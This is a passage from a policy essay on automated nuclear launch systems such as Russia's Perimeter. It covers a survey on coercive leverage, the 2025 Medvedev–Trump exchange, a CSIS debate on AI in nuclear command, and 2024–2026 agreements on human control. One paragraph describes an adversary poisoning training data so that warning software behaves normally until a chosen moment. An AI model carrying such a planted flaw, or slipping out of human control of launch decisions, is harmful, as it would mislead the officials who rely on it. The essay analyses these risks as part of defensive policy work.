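MPs were less willing to cross the line when a machine controlled the launch, even though they did not think a launch any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of how likely a launch was when the system was novel and nobody could bargain with it, and therefore more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Either could be right, but the second would give a rival leverage even if no one in the target government thought its threat more credible.

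The sample of MPs is also small. The nine-point difference is a net change of about ten people. Its *p*-value is about 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 50. If automation had no effect on any of the three outcomes that Schwartz and Horowitz report for the MPs, and the tests were independent, at least one would still have a *p*-value that low about 6 per cent of the time. The results from the public are in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely.

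### From a survey to a crisis

In the survey scenario, intelligence agencies confirm that the machine exists, which is the hardest thing for a state making such a threat to prove. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that no government would share the source code, for fear of revealing a weakness. They add that if automation brings leverage, a state has a reason to claim it has automated without taking the risk of doing so. A leader's public statements would put his reputation at stake, and spies might learn something, but a real target would probably be much less certain than the survey's respondents that the machine existed.

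The two versions also differ in more than who decides. In the automated one, Putin makes an additional public announcement and switches on a system, and either step might signal determination whatever the technology. Some of the effect might appear if he publicly gave the same authority to a general. Adding that condition could separate the effect of automation from the effect of signaling determination.

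The MPs answered alone, with nothing at stake and no advice from allies or officials. Few of them would take part in the real decision, and the average MP is no expert on nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz chose a hard test of whether automated threats give leverage in some respects, since Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to Estonia, but Russia's earlier nuclear threats and its past deployment of a semi-automatic system made the test easier. Threats under human control can also be frightening enough. When Putin was in charge of the decision, American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

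The survey measures how a target might react, but a leader deciding whether to switch on such a machine must also consider what happens if the target resists. If automation made NATO 9 percentage points more likely to give way, and Putin valued Estonia at one hundredth of the harm of a nuclear war, the expected gain would be 0.09 × 0.01, or 0.0009 of that harm. An added risk of nuclear war greater than about one in 1,100 would outweigh it. The actual risk would be far higher, since almost half of the public in the first study still favoured crossing the line, and a working machine would then fire. A calculating leader would therefore do better to bluff than to build the machine, and an opponent who made the same calculation would know this.

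### Medvedev, Trump and the dead hand

In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president of Russia and deputy chairman of its Security Council, mentioned the dead hand to President Trump. After Trump shortened his deadline for a ceasefire in Ukraine, Medvedev warned on 28 July that this was a step towards war, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). Trump called him a "failed former President", told him to watch his words, and described the Russian and Indian economies as dead.

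Medvedev replied on the messaging service Telegram on Thursday 31 July, in a post with a laughing emoji. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported in *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of 'walking dead'* (2025) that he suggested Trump recall his favourite films about the walking dead and consider how dangerous a "dead hand" can be, "even one that doesn't exist in nature". The German broadcaster DW (2025) translated the phrase as "the fabled 'Dead Hand'", which loses some of the joke. Axios dates the post to Friday, but TASS reported it at 12:06 on Thursday.

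On Friday 1 August Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's "foolish and inflammatory statements are more than just that". Axios reported that they were going close to Russian waters, though Trump's post did not say so, and DW corrected its own report of their destination. Trump did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The Navy and the Pentagon would not comment, so the public does not know whether any submarine moved.

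Stewart, Landay and Jones of Reuters reported that, before Trump's announcement, American officials had not regarded Medvedev's comments as a serious threat. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told them that missile submarines "are always there" and need no repositioning to strike Russia. He also thought Trump was creating a "commitment trap" by encouraging people to expect that he might use nuclear weapons. The following Monday, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, urged everyone to be very cautious with nuclear rhetoric and also said that American submarines are always on alert (Shelton (2025), in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*).

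The exchange did not test whether automated threats give a state leverage. Medvedev set no red line, tied no demand to the dead hand, and did not claim that anyone had switched it on. Even taken seriously, his remark was about a system for retaliating after an attack on Russia, while the quarrel was about sanctions and a ceasefire. His joke was also vaguer than the vague nuclear threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested on their respondents, which was less credible and less effective than either of their explicit threats.

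The episode shows how one president responded when someone invoked a dead hand. Trump pointed to submarines that were already at sea and did not suggest that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. The episode also shows that careless words alone can draw a nuclear signal from the other side.

### Whether to match the machine

Chicken has a different structure from the earlier race game, in which automating was the best reply to a rival that had automated. In this version, with invented numbers, two states want the same territory, and each either keeps the ability to back down or automates its threat. A state gains 5 if it wins the dispute and loses 5 if it gives way, and each side loses 100 if they go to war.

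| | B can back down | B's machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| **A can back down** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +5 |
| **A's machine decides** | A: +5, B: −5 | A: −100, B: −100 |

If B's machine is already on, A loses 5 by giving way and 100 by matching it, so leverage is a reason for A to automate only if B has not. Uncertainty also has the opposite effect from the one it had in the race. Let *q* be the chance that B has already automated. Automating brings A 5(1 − *q*) − 100*q* on average, and holding back brings −5*q*. Automating is better only if *q* is below 5 per cent, meaning A is more than 95 per cent sure that B has not automated. The danger is that both states automate because each is that sure about the other, which is why Kahn's race to publish first is alarming.

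An automated launch system gives a state no leverage over a rival that doesn't know about it. The public learned of Perimeter only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so Soviet leaders were evidently not using it to extract concessions.

An automated defender might still resist better if its system were running before the invasion. If NATO had already announced that its aircraft would attack any invader automatically, Russia would have to decide whether to start a war that neither side could stop. But NATO would have to keep the system on in peacetime for every border it wanted to protect, and trust it to distinguish an invasion from an exercise. If NATO switched its system on only after Putin had announced his own, NATO's would launch the aircraft, and Russia's would detect them and fire.

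A machine that responded only to nuclear attacks, like the automatic mode Lowther and McGiffin propose for crises, would avoid that collision but add little deterrence. Once Putin had handed his decision to a computer, no threat of retaliation could influence it. Such a threat could deter him only while he was deciding whether to switch the computer on, and Britain's submarines already pose that threat.

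### Replies short of matching

Survivable forces do not remove this kind of pressure by themselves, since Britain already has them in the Estonian scenario. Schwartz and Horowitz still call a stronger second strike the surest way to avoid an "automated threat trap". Their advice is most convincing as a response to the fear of decapitation, which is a separate, defensive reason to automate.

Their other suggestions are meant to keep the rival from automating. Governments could threaten in advance to sanction any state they found building an automatic launcher. They could also negotiate a binding ban and write it into their own laws, although Schwartz and Horowitz think compliance might be impossible to verify. Verification is less difficult when a state uses automation for coercion, because it could hide a dead hand from inspectors but could not threaten a target with one without revealing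 it. A ban on announcing such systems would at least expose the breaches that matter most in bargaining.

NATO could also rehearse its response, as Schwartz and Horowitz recommend, and look for actions that the machine's rules do not cover. Putin's red line in the scenario concerns missiles and strike aircraft, so troops and ammunition could still reach Estonia by land or sea. He could broaden the rules, but every extra trigger would raise the risk that a routine flight or a sensor fault set off the launch, and Russia would suffer the retaliation.

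The best-established reply is to station troops where an attack would make it hard for their government to stay out of the war. Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, so a Russian invasion force would probably have to fight British soldiers before any ultimatum about aircraft took effect. The soldiers' presence commits Britain much as a machine would, but their commanders can still agree to a ceasefire.

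## Whether other states have followed

Perimeter has been in service for more than forty years, and the public has known about it for more than thirty. If a rival's automation compelled others to automate, some state should have copied Perimeter by now. According to the public record, the United States has not, though it had the most money and the most direct reason to do so. For part of that time, however, Americans outside the intelligence agencies did not know Perimeter existed.

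### The American command missiles

The United States had command missiles first. In the 1960s the Air Force introduced the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. It was eventually deployed on a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri. If an attack wrecked the ordinary links, officers would record a launch order on the transmitter and fire the missile, which would broadcast the order to the forces below as it flew.

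Perimeter's missiles do much the same job, but the American system lacked the steps that come before the broadcast in Podvig's account. It had no sensors to detect nuclear explosions and no bunker crew waiting for contact with Washington to fail. Someone with the authority to order a launch first had to do so, and other people then had to fire the rocket. Both superpowers had automated the transmission of an order, but only the Soviet Union made giving the order depend on what its sensors detected.

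The Air Force retired its command missiles in 1991, six years after Perimeter entered service, and left their job to aircraft, satellites and ground stations. This is weak evidence that Washington refused to follow Moscow, because a state cannot copy a system it does not know about, and Blair did not describe Perimeter in the American press until 1993. American intelligence may have known more than the press, but nothing Washington did before 1993 counts as a considered decision against a dead hand. The next two decades were also an easy test of whether Washington would follow, since the two countries were cutting their arsenals and had little reason to fear a surprise attack.

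The years since Russia seized Crimea in 2014 are a harder case. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, and Congress wrote a similar principle into law in 2024. Lowther and McGiffin, who called for an American dead hand, were not among the officials who would have to run one. Shanahan, who then headed the Pentagon's AI centre, said a month after their first article that nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back from using AI. The United States could have built such a system in secret, as the Soviet Union did.

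Uncrewed delivery is a cleaner test, because Russia has been open about its Poseidon drone since Putin presented it in a speech in 2018. The US Air Force designed the B-21 bomber so that it could one day fly without a crew, but has kept people aboard, as General Rand had wanted for nuclear missions. However, the United States never had much use for its own Poseidon. Russia built the drone to get past missile defences, and Russia's own defences are far too thin to stop the American missile force. The US decision not to copy Poseidon therefore doesn't show that it resisted pressure to do so.

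North Korea comes closest to having followed Russia. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. Outsiders do not know whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers who already have their orders. Either would fit Horowitz's expectation that highly vulnerable states will be the most tempted to automate. South Korea has said it would strike the North's leaders in reply to a nuclear attack, so the North had sufficient motive without Russia's example.

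### What American commanders want from AI

American commanders want more AI, but in the steps before the decision. General Cotton argued for faster analysis with a human in the loop in the autumn of 2024, and later before the Senate. In a talk that November at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, he presented AI as a way to make the nuclear enterprise more efficient, as the chair of a later event there recalled in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). His successor, Admiral Correll, took the same position in 2025 and again in 2026.

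The reasons for this are mostly about the work itself. Sensors produce more data than officers can read in the short time they have, which would be true even if Russia and China had no AI. Even Correll's testimony to Congress on China's forces, in March 2026, barely mentioned AI. Commanders who ask Congress for money have a strong incentive to point to a rival's lead, so the absence of that argument is some evidence that they see no such lead in nuclear command, or do not think it matters much.

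The language of competition is much stronger in AI policy generally. President Trump has called for the United States to win a "race" for "global dominance" in the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. If American commanders of conventional forces feel obliged to keep up, the software they buy to do so could end up shaping what a president sees in a nuclear crisis, which is what worries Shanahan.

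### Buying time or handing over judgement

The CSIS event was a January 2025 debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in nuclear command. Sarah Mineiro, a consultant who used to work at the Pentagon, spoke in favour and Scharre against.

Mineiro noted that AI is already used in nuclear systems, for example to process signals from missile-warning sensors. Her main argument was that AI would give people longer to think about what to do, by classifying incoming objects and working out their paths sooner. She wanted AI in nearly every part of these systems except the release of weapons.

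Scharre replied that people can lose control of a decision while formally keeping it, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. He also thought the software's failures would be hard to foresee because there is so little real data on nuclear war. Operators might come to trust a program that worked well in peacetime, and it might then fail in the first real crisis because the situation was unlike anything in its training data. An enemy could make this worse by planting false examples in that data, so that the software behaved normally until the enemy chose to exploit the flaw.

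He also doubted that AI would save as much time as Mineiro hoped, because a president would still have to decide whether to believe an algorithm's recommendation. If faster assessment saves five minutes but the president's advisers argue about the result for six, the decision takes a minute longer.

Scharre thought that software that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time is good enough for many jobs but not for this one. Because real attacks are rare, the problem is worse than those figures suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning program examines 1,000 doubtful objects a year and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. It will raise about one false alarm a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000 and that the program never misses one. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will then be real, although the program is right 99.9 per cent of the time.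 A second, independent check that lets through one false alarm in 1,000 would bring the odds to about even. By the earlier calculation, a president should fire at even odds only if waiting during a real attack would be at least as bad as starting a war by mistake.

The best objection to Scharre came from Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who pointed out that people had caused many of the accidents Scharre listed. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for 36 hours. An automatic alert might have caught the error. Scharre agreed that simple checks would help, but he worried about systems too complicated for their operators to understand. He contrasted these with self-driving cars, which may already be safer than human drivers. Engineers got them there by testing them on real roads and accepting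 some crashes, which they can't do with nuclear warning software.

By the end the two were closer than their opening speeches suggested:

| Step | Mineiro | Scharre |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and identifying objects | Use AI | Use it where there is plenty of data, for instance to recognise a mobile launcher |
| Judging whether an attack is coming | Use AI to analyse the data, and leave the judgement to people | Do not use AI to predict a surprise attack |
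| Choosing a response | Use AI for planning and exercises beforehand, not to write the response | Keep AI out |
| Ordering the launch | A person decides | A person decides |

They still disagreed about the second row, but Mineiro conceded a point. She had said responsibility always comes back to the person who makes the decision. Heather Williams of CSIS, who chaired the debate, asked whether it would always be possible to trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to the information and something went wrong. "No," Mineiro answered. "You would not." Under a rule that a human must decide, it is therefore possible to tell who gave the order, but not who or what persuaded him that an attack was under way.

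Scharre's example of a sensible use, recognising mobile launchers, passes his test of reliability because the task has good data and clear right answers. But Shanahan thinks this use is especially destabilising, and neither of them discussed the fact that the problem gets worse as the software gets better.

Rivals played almost no part in the argument for the motion. Mineiro mentioned Russian and Chinese investment in AI only when Andrews asked how adversaries might react to American adoption. A journalist then asked whether China's move towards launch on warning raised the stakes. Mineiro disputed the premise, saying the United States already accepts no risk in nuclear command. Scharre thought China's buildup and Russia's nuclear threats did raise the stakes, but he took this as a reason to be careful with the technology.

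### Britain's slow posture

Britain has faced a Russia with Perimeter for as long as the United States has, with a much smaller force designed to wait before firing. Since it gave up its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, all its own nuclear weapons have been on four submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. British governments have said that the missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. A Russian missile would reach London sooner than Washington, but the shorter warning matters little because the submarine on patrol does not have to fire before the missile lands.

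Britain slowed its launch posture after Perimeter became public knowledge. During the Cold War a British submarine could fire within minutes of an order, but the government relaxed this to days in its 1998 defence review. Ministers later concluded that the threat had grown. In response, they abandoned a plan in 2021 to cut the stockpile to 180 warheads and allowed it to rise to as many as 260. In 2025 they announced that they would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the government promised that nuclear weapons would remain under human political control at all times.

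This is good evidence that a state can face a rival's dead hand for decades without building its own, but weaker evidence that survivable weapons are the reason. Britain is an ally of the United States, so anyone planning to attack it must also consider the American submarines at sea. Britain's own force is also more vulnerable. If an enemy had an even chance of sinking each submarine on patrol, Britain, with one boat at sea, would lose its ability to retaliate half the time, while the United States, with eight, almost never would. On Horowitz's theory, Britain should therefore be more nervous than the United States. Either British governments are very confident that the boat will stay hidden, or they rely on their allies more than their independent deterrent implies.

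### Agreeing not to automate

States can also try to escape a race by agreement. Biden and Xi did this in the narrowest form with their statement on human control in Peru in November 2024. Scharre called Xi's agreement "a huge diplomatic win", but thought that governments now had to work out what human control means in practice and turn it into internal guidance. The statement may make each side less suspicious that the other has automated the launch order, but it doesn't reduce suspicion that the other has automated warning and advice.

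A year later, on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further and adopted Resolution 80/23. It demanded that states keep human control and oversight over all nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", according to the UN press release. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

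States could vote against the resolution without supporting automation. The United States, Britain and France had jointly promised human control in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2022 review conference. The resolution went further than that promise by covering the whole command system. It also described the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, language that nuclear powers generally dislike.

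Washington also objected to the UN as the setting. The same autumn, it voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024, and explained that it would reject any UN effort to assert control over AI. The nuclear resolution nevertheless puts the risks of AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the General Assembly's next session, according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

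The three largest nuclear powers came closer to a joint commitment in the autumn of 2026. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, the South China Morning Post reported that American, Russian and Chinese working teams had spent weeks looking for something their leaders could sign. According to the summary in Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, AI in nuclear command was the main candidate, and the teams discussed rules to prevent automated decisions on nuclear use.

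The choice of AI in nuclear weapons as a topic suggests that agreeing on it would require few concessions. Washington wanted to talk about controls on the three arsenals, which Beijing has long refused. A source quoted in VietTimes' *Ông Trump, ông Tập và ông Putin có thể cùng bàn cách* called AI in nuclear weapons a relatively safe option, easy to achieve and in line with earlier policy. Even so, Moscow hesitated. It resisted commitments that might limit its military freedom of action, and it had not publicly supported the American and Chinese position on human control.

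The talks ended without an agreement on AI. None of the four points in the text published by China Military, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), mentions the technology. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it, according to CNA's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said contacts would continue at working level, so AI could come up again.

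Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that competition over AI would not affect this. VOA notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

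Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations, but looser because a person can be "involved" in a launch without controlling it. Liao, who supports the idea, warned that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under the pressure of war could come to depend on the machine's recommendations.

Russia's absence matters more than the loose wording, because Russia is the only one of the three known to have a dead hand. It could probably promise human control and keep Perimeter if a duty officer in the bunker still has to turn the key. If the equipment can also issue the order by itself, as Khalin has written, whether Russia kept the promise would depend on which mode it had selected, and an inspector who visited the bunker could not know which mode Russia would select later.
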